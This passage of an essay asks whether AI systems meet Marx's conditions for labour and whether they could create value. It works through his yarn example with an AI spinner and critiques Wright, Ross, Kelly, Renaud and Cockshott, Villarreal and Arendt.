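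Villarreal's earlier essay in Cosmonaut, *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (2023), compares image generators to the market for commissioned art, where a client gives a short description and gets a picture back. For the client, there may be nothing more to it. But Marx's comparison of the bee and the architect is about how a thing is made, not how good it is, so a client's satisfaction with a picture can't show whether its maker had a plan or a purpose.

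Marx's condition of sustained attention is even harder to apply. An agent can work for days, but so can a steam engine, and Marx also requires an effort of will to keep in step with the purpose, especially when the work is dull. Morley notes that AlphaGo needed 30 million games to become superhuman, and that any human would get bored long before that. A model that can't get bored might meet Marx's condition effortlessly, or it might have no will to keep in step, and its steady output doesn't show which is true. Observers can check whether an agent notices and corrects its own drift from the goal, but in the Bun job an engineer was also there to keep it on course.

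### Sceptics and the shrinking remainder

In *Beyond the Hype*, Costello (2026) thinks people see too much in AI systems. He begins with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who decided in May 2026, after three days of conversation with Claude, that it was conscious. Costello finds the mistake understandable, given how AI companies talk about their products, and calls "artificial intelligence" a clever marketing term. He describes a language model as a program that adjusts its parameters to get better at predicting a suitable response.

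Predicting text is a reasonable summary of what language models are trained to do, but it doesn't settle what a trained model does. Anthropic found a model that chose a rhyme early, which is a good way to predict the end of a couplet. Similarly, biologists had to study how bees build their combs to learn whether they plan them, because knowing that natural selection produced bees doesn't answer that question.

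Other writers on the left disagree about where the technology is heading. Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, rejects as false propaganda the idea that AGI might come from "scaling", roughly making models bigger and training them on more data. Kevin Courtney, a former general secretary of the National Education Union in Britain, warns that underestimating AI leads to poor strategy.

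Villarreal agrees with Courtney on this point and thinks that dismissing AI has become a habit on the left. The *n+1* editorial expected progress to stall, but Villarreal replies that AI systems have since solved well-known mathematical problems and broken into real computer systems, which they couldn't do a year earlier. Villarreal borrows the term "remainder humanism" from Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines* for defining the human as whatever machines can't yet do, a remainder that keeps shrinking as machines improve. Weatherby accepts that language models really use language but won't call them intelligent. Villarreal sees this as another retreat and argues that using language may itself be thinking. On this view, language models are on a direct path to AGI, which Villarreal expects by 2040.

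The charge of remainder humanism is fair against anyone who used to think a prior plan was enough to distinguish the architect from the bee and now also demands brilliance, but it is less fair against someone who says that a worker must know the purpose of the work. Marx's German text contained that requirement long before computers existed, and it looks new only to readers who know the passage from Moore's translation.

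Marx doesn't explain what knowing a purpose involves, though. It could mean being able to state the goal, use it to choose between options and notice when the work is going wrong. Agents can now do much of this, but not reliably. If it means being conscious of the goal, as in the French version, we can't find out whether a model knows its purpose by asking it. A system trained on human writing could describe its aims convincingly whether or not it was conscious of them, so Dawkins couldn't determine this from three days of conversation.

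## If an AI system can plan, does it perform labour and create value?

An AI agent that met all three of Marx's conditions would perform labour as the bee passage describes it, but it wouldn't necessarily create value, because plenty of human labour creates none. Someone who knits a scarf for their own child has a plan, a purpose and the patience to finish, and the scarf is useful. But the scarf has no value in Marx's sense, because only commodities, which people produce for exchange, have value.

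The "Perfect Machines" draft argues that a machine could plan as the architect does, but it does not claim that such a machine would create value. It rejects the syllogism that labour creates value, AGI can labour, and therefore AGI creates value. The scarf is a counterexample to the first premise, because in Marx's theory labour creates value only under certain social conditions. His readers disagree about whether a machine could ever meet those conditions.

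### Twenty pounds of yarn

Marx turns to value in the second section of the chapter, where a capitalist sets out to make money from yarn. Marx assumes that two hours of average labour add one shilling of value. A day's labour-power costs three shillings, because producing what a worker needs to live for a day takes six hours of labour.

At first the spinner works for only six hours and turns 10 lb of cotton into yarn. The cotton costs 10s, the wear on the spindle comes to 2s and the spinning adds 3s. The yarn is therefore worth 15s, which is what the capitalist has paid out. He protests that he went without luxuries to invest the money. He even claims that he worked too, by supervising, and Marx has the manager hide a smile at this.

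But the capitalist paid 3s for a whole day of the spinner's labour-power. In twelve hours the spinner uses up 20s worth of cotton and 4s worth of spindle and adds 6s of value, so the yarn is worth 30s. The capitalist has paid only 27s, including the 3s for labour-power, and the remaining 3s is surplus-value. He paid the full value of everything he bought, so nobody was cheated. He gains because a day's labour-power costs less than the value a day's labour adds.

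If an AI system replaced the spinner and made the same 20 lb of yarn with nobody tending it, Marx's theory would treat it as constant capital, like the spindle. If its wear came to 3s, a made-up figure chosen to match the wage, that sum would represent six hours that people spent building the system. The system would pass that value on to the yarn without adding any.

| | Human spinner | AI system |
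|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 20s | 20s |
| Wear on the spindle | 4s | 4s |
| Spinning | 6s (twelve hours' labour) | 3s (wear on the system) |
| Value of the yarn | 30s | 27s |
| What the capitalist pays | 27s | 27s |
| Surplus-value | 3s | none |

How well the system plans does not affect these figures. When Marx calculates value, he ignores what is special about spinning and counts only the hours, so he treats the spinner's labour as the same as that of someone boring cannon. The philosopher Pasquinelli similarly writes that theories that explain automation through value "usually remain agnostic to its design".

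The yarn is worth 27s only once AI spinning has become normal. Value depends on the labour time necessary under prevailing conditions, so while most mills employ human spinners, 20 lb of yarn is still worth 30s. The first mill to install the system can sell at that value and keep 3s, which is no more than it made before, so it would have little reason to switch. If wear on the system were only 1s, the mill would make 5s until its rivals bought the same system and the value of the yarn fell to 25s. A company whose profits rise after it adopts AI therefore doesn't refute Marx, but this also makes it hard to test his theory against any one company's accounts.

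The example shows how the theory works but doesn't prove it. Both columns describe the same yarn, and they differ only because of Marx's rule that machines pass on value without creating it. Someone who doubts the rule will want to know why twelve hours of human spinning add 6s when the machine adds only the value of its wear.

### Powers that only humans have

Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, illustrates this doubt with a thought experiment. A taxi company hides its drivers in boxes, then replaces them with robots that cost as much to run as the drivers' wages. The robots drive just as the drivers did, so customers notice nothing and the company's profit stays the same. If the drivers created surplus-value, the robots seem to create it too.

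Wright wants to defend Marx but rejects most of the usual replies. He says the claim that value is a social relation between people only restates the theory. Some reply that workers can go on strike, but he answers that machines break down, and profit stops in both cases. He also rejects an answer based on the bee and the architect. He argues that all animals and sophisticated robots have plans of a kind, and that in any case only behaviour matters for surplus-value, however it comes about.

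Wright answers that the experiment covers too short a period. If people start ordering more restaurant meals at home, the human drivers notice and deliver food between fares, while the robots carry on as before. Wright concludes that humans have "universal causal powers" and machines only particular ones. He argues that only humans can work harder or find smarter methods in any job they do, so only they can change the level of profit.

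This answer assumes that machines can't adapt, which was easier to believe in 2021. A model has since supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm, which is surely a smarter method, and an agent with access to a taxi company's data could probably spot a rise in food orders. Wright allows for this, since he expects future machines to become "hybrid capital", which would create surplus-value for a while and then become obsolete. On his view, whether AI creates value depends on how adaptable it is, and the best current systems may already create it in some jobs.

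Marx's spinner is a bigger problem for Wright, because the spinner invents nothing and works at an average pace. The surplus first appears when the working day grows from six hours to twelve, which fits Wright's claim that Marx's theory explains changes in profit. But the spinner then goes on producing 3 shillings of surplus-value every day without any further change, so an ability to improve the work can't explain why the spinner keeps creating value.

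*The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ross, 2023), a reply in the same magazine, objects that Marx never explains value by human creativity. Ross's example is Albert Einstein, who developed special relativity in his spare time while working at a patent office. The theory later transformed industry, so Wright would have to call Einstein a tremendous source of profit. Ross says that for Marx, only Einstein's work at the patent office contributed to profits. Even that is doubtful, because the Swiss patent office was a government agency, not run for profit. But Ross is right that a useful idea and a source of surplus-value are different things in Marx's theory.

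### Who sells the labour-power?

Ross thinks that profit under capitalism comes from wage labour. Capitalists buy and sell machines, whereas workers sell their own labour-power. The "Perfect Machines" draft reaches a similar conclusion about AGI, which would have to own its labour-power and sell it as a wage worker does. Kjøsen, the draft's apparent author, had already applied Marx's theory of value to a future with androids in a 2013 study that he and Steinhoff mention.

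Current AI systems don't sell their labour-power. A firm that rents a language model pays the company that owns it, just as someone who hires a horse pays the horse's owner. Marx compares buying a day's labour-power to hiring a horse for the day, but the two differ in this respect, because workers sell their own labour-power.

But creating value doesn't require selling labour-power. A weaver who owns a loom and sells the cloth creates value without working for a wage. The condition fits surplus-value better, but slavery makes even that uncertain. Ross says Marx makes it clear that a slave produces no surplus-value. Yet in the German text of his chapter on the working day, Marx writes that when American plantations began growing cotton for export, overworking the slaves became a matter of producing surplus-value (*Mehrwert*). Edward Aveling's translation of the chapter, in the 1887 English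 edition, has "surplus-labour" instead. If slaves can produce surplus-value for a world market, workers don't have to own their labour-power to do so, and a company's ownership of an AGI doesn't by itself rule out the AGI producing surplus-value.

Ross also argues from competition. If a robot costs less than the goods it makes over its lifetime are worth, investors will build more of these robots until the price of the goods falls and the profit disappears. A capitalist with a monopoly on the robot could keep making extra profit, but only at the expense of competitors. The same doesn't happen with workers, because capitalists can't manufacture more of them. Workers also own no means of production, so they have to accept whatever wages the market offers.

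If surplus-value depends on the wage relation, a change in the law could turn a machine into a source of it. *Free Robot Labour* (Kelly, 2026) begins from Marx's definition of labour and considers three possible futures. In the first, artificial labour is impossible, and AI brings overproduction and unemployment. In the second, machines labour but stay tied to the platforms that own them. In the third, which Kelly calls "Double Freedom for Robots", robots are legally free but depend on capital in practice. The name comes from Marx's ironic description of wage workers as free to sell their labour-power and free of any property they could live on.

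*Free Robot Labour!* (Hughes, 2026) summarises Kelly's argument that capitalists will have the same incentives to turn machines into insecure free workers as they had with people. It is hard to see why the owner of a capable model would agree to this. An owner who frees a slave no longer has to feed them when there is no work, but an AI company can simply switch off an idle model or rent it to someone else. Kelly has to assume that capitalists as a class would gain more from free machines than the machines' owners would lose.

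Freeing the machine would also have a strange effect on the yarn's value. An AI spinner that added 3s a day to the yarn as property might add 6s by doing the same work once it owned itself and sold its labour-power for 3s a day. Someone who holds that value is a social relation can accept this, but must also accept that nothing about the machine itself explains the difference.

### An economy of robots

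Renaud and Cockshott doubt that labour is the only possible basis for a theory of value. You could instead measure the value of everything by the oil needed to make it. It takes less than a barrel of oil to produce a barrel of oil, so oil would yield a surplus just as labour-power does. Renaud and Cockshott prefer labour because it predicts prices better. They report a correlation above 95%, across a country's industries, between the labour an output requires and the money it sells for. They take this to mean that labour accounts for 95% of the variation, but with a correlation of 0.95 it would account for only about 90%. Some of the correlation may also reflect industry size, since bigger industries both employ more labour and sell more.

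Renaud and Cockshott attribute labour's importance to human adaptability. A horse can pull a load but can't spin or tend the sails of a ship. People can do almost any job, though not always very well, so every industry needs them. In 2016 no robot was nearly as adaptable. Renaud and Cockshott's university had a clothes-folding robot that weighed a ton and needed a specially strengthened floor.

A model by the mathematician John von Neumann can describe an economy in which robots do every job. It treats labour as another product, made from food, clothes and other goods, so the equations still work if robots replace the workers. The economy still has competing firms, prices and profits, but no human workers or consumers. The model's rate of profit equals its rate of growth. For example, if ten robots can maintain themselves and build one more in a year, someone who starts with ten ends the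 year with eleven. If the price of a robot stays the same, that is a profit of 10%.

Competition can't remove this profit, because the eleventh robot is worth as much as each of the others. This is a problem for Ross, who imagines a robot that works ten hours a day, spending four hours maintaining and reproducing itself and six making a widget. He concludes that the price of the widget will fall to zero. But the owner could use those six hours to build more robots instead, and wouldn't give widgets away while robots still sold for anything.

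A Marxist could reply that the widget contains no human labour, so the owner's profit isn't surplus-value. This reply keeps the definition of surplus-value but abandons the claim that all profit comes from human labour. Renaud and Cockshott accept that human labour would no longer regulate prices in such an economy. The owners might not want it to grow. They could have the robots make luxuries for them, and workers would then be "functionally redundant".

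In a 2023 essay in Cosmonaut, Villarreal keeps the link between labour and value but extends it to machines, agreeing with Wright that a machine able to do everything a human worker does could create value. The essay takes its standard for such a machine from *Classical Econophysics* (2009), by Cockshott, Wright and others, which says that universal robots would need to model the world, share a language, plan and divide up tasks, and deal with humans as equivalents. Language models can now do much of this on a computer, but robots are still far less versatile than people at physical work.

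Villarreal expects such machines to drive down wages because they wouldn't need sleep. Firms might also stop investing in better specialised equipment if they could buy more general-purpose machines instead. In October 2026 Villarreal went further, predicting that AGI would become "the foundation of a new economic logic". But the 2023 essay also describes these machines as perfect slaves. Villarreal therefore has to assume that being able to do any job is enough to create value, whoever owns the worker, which Ross and the "Perfect Machines" draft deny.

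### Arendt's objection

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt thought the bee passage had little to do with the rest of Marx's theory. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she distinguishes labour, which keeps people alive and has to be repeated, from work, which makes lasting things. Cooking dinner is labour, and building the dinner table is work. In a note on the passage, she says that Marx is describing work, which isn't really his concern. As proof, she says that imagination, which seems so important in the passage, plays no role in his labour theory.

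Arendt's distinction doesn't fit the passage very well. Marx means the passage to cover every labour process, including those she would call labour. A cook has an idea of the dinner before starting, even though it will be gone by the evening. Engels had already divided the two English words differently, in a note to the same chapter. He suggests "work" for the process that makes useful things and "labour" for the process that creates value. In Engels's terms the bee passage describes work, and the chapter's two sections follow the same distinction.

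Arendt's point about imagination is stronger, at least if she means Marx's theory of value. When Marx calculates the value of yarn, he counts the cotton, the wear on the tools and the hours of labour, but not the quality of the spinner's ideas. Arendt also quotes his remark that Milton produced *Paradise Lost* for the same reason that a silkworm produces silk. Marx makes this remark while explaining which workers produce surplus-value. Milton, who later sold the poem for £5, did not produce any, but a hack who writes books to a publisher's orders, and who may have far less imagination, does so because he works for a capitalist.

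Planning still affects value indirectly. Labour creates value only if it makes something useful, and wasted effort doesn't count. Marx's example is a capitalist who insists on a gold spindle, which adds no more value to the yarn than a steel one would. Planning also takes time. If a firm sells a building, the hours its architects need to design it count towards the building's value along with the bricklayers' hours. On the standard reading of Marx, if an AI system took over the design, the architects' hours would no longer count and the system would pass on only its own cost, even if it produced a better design.
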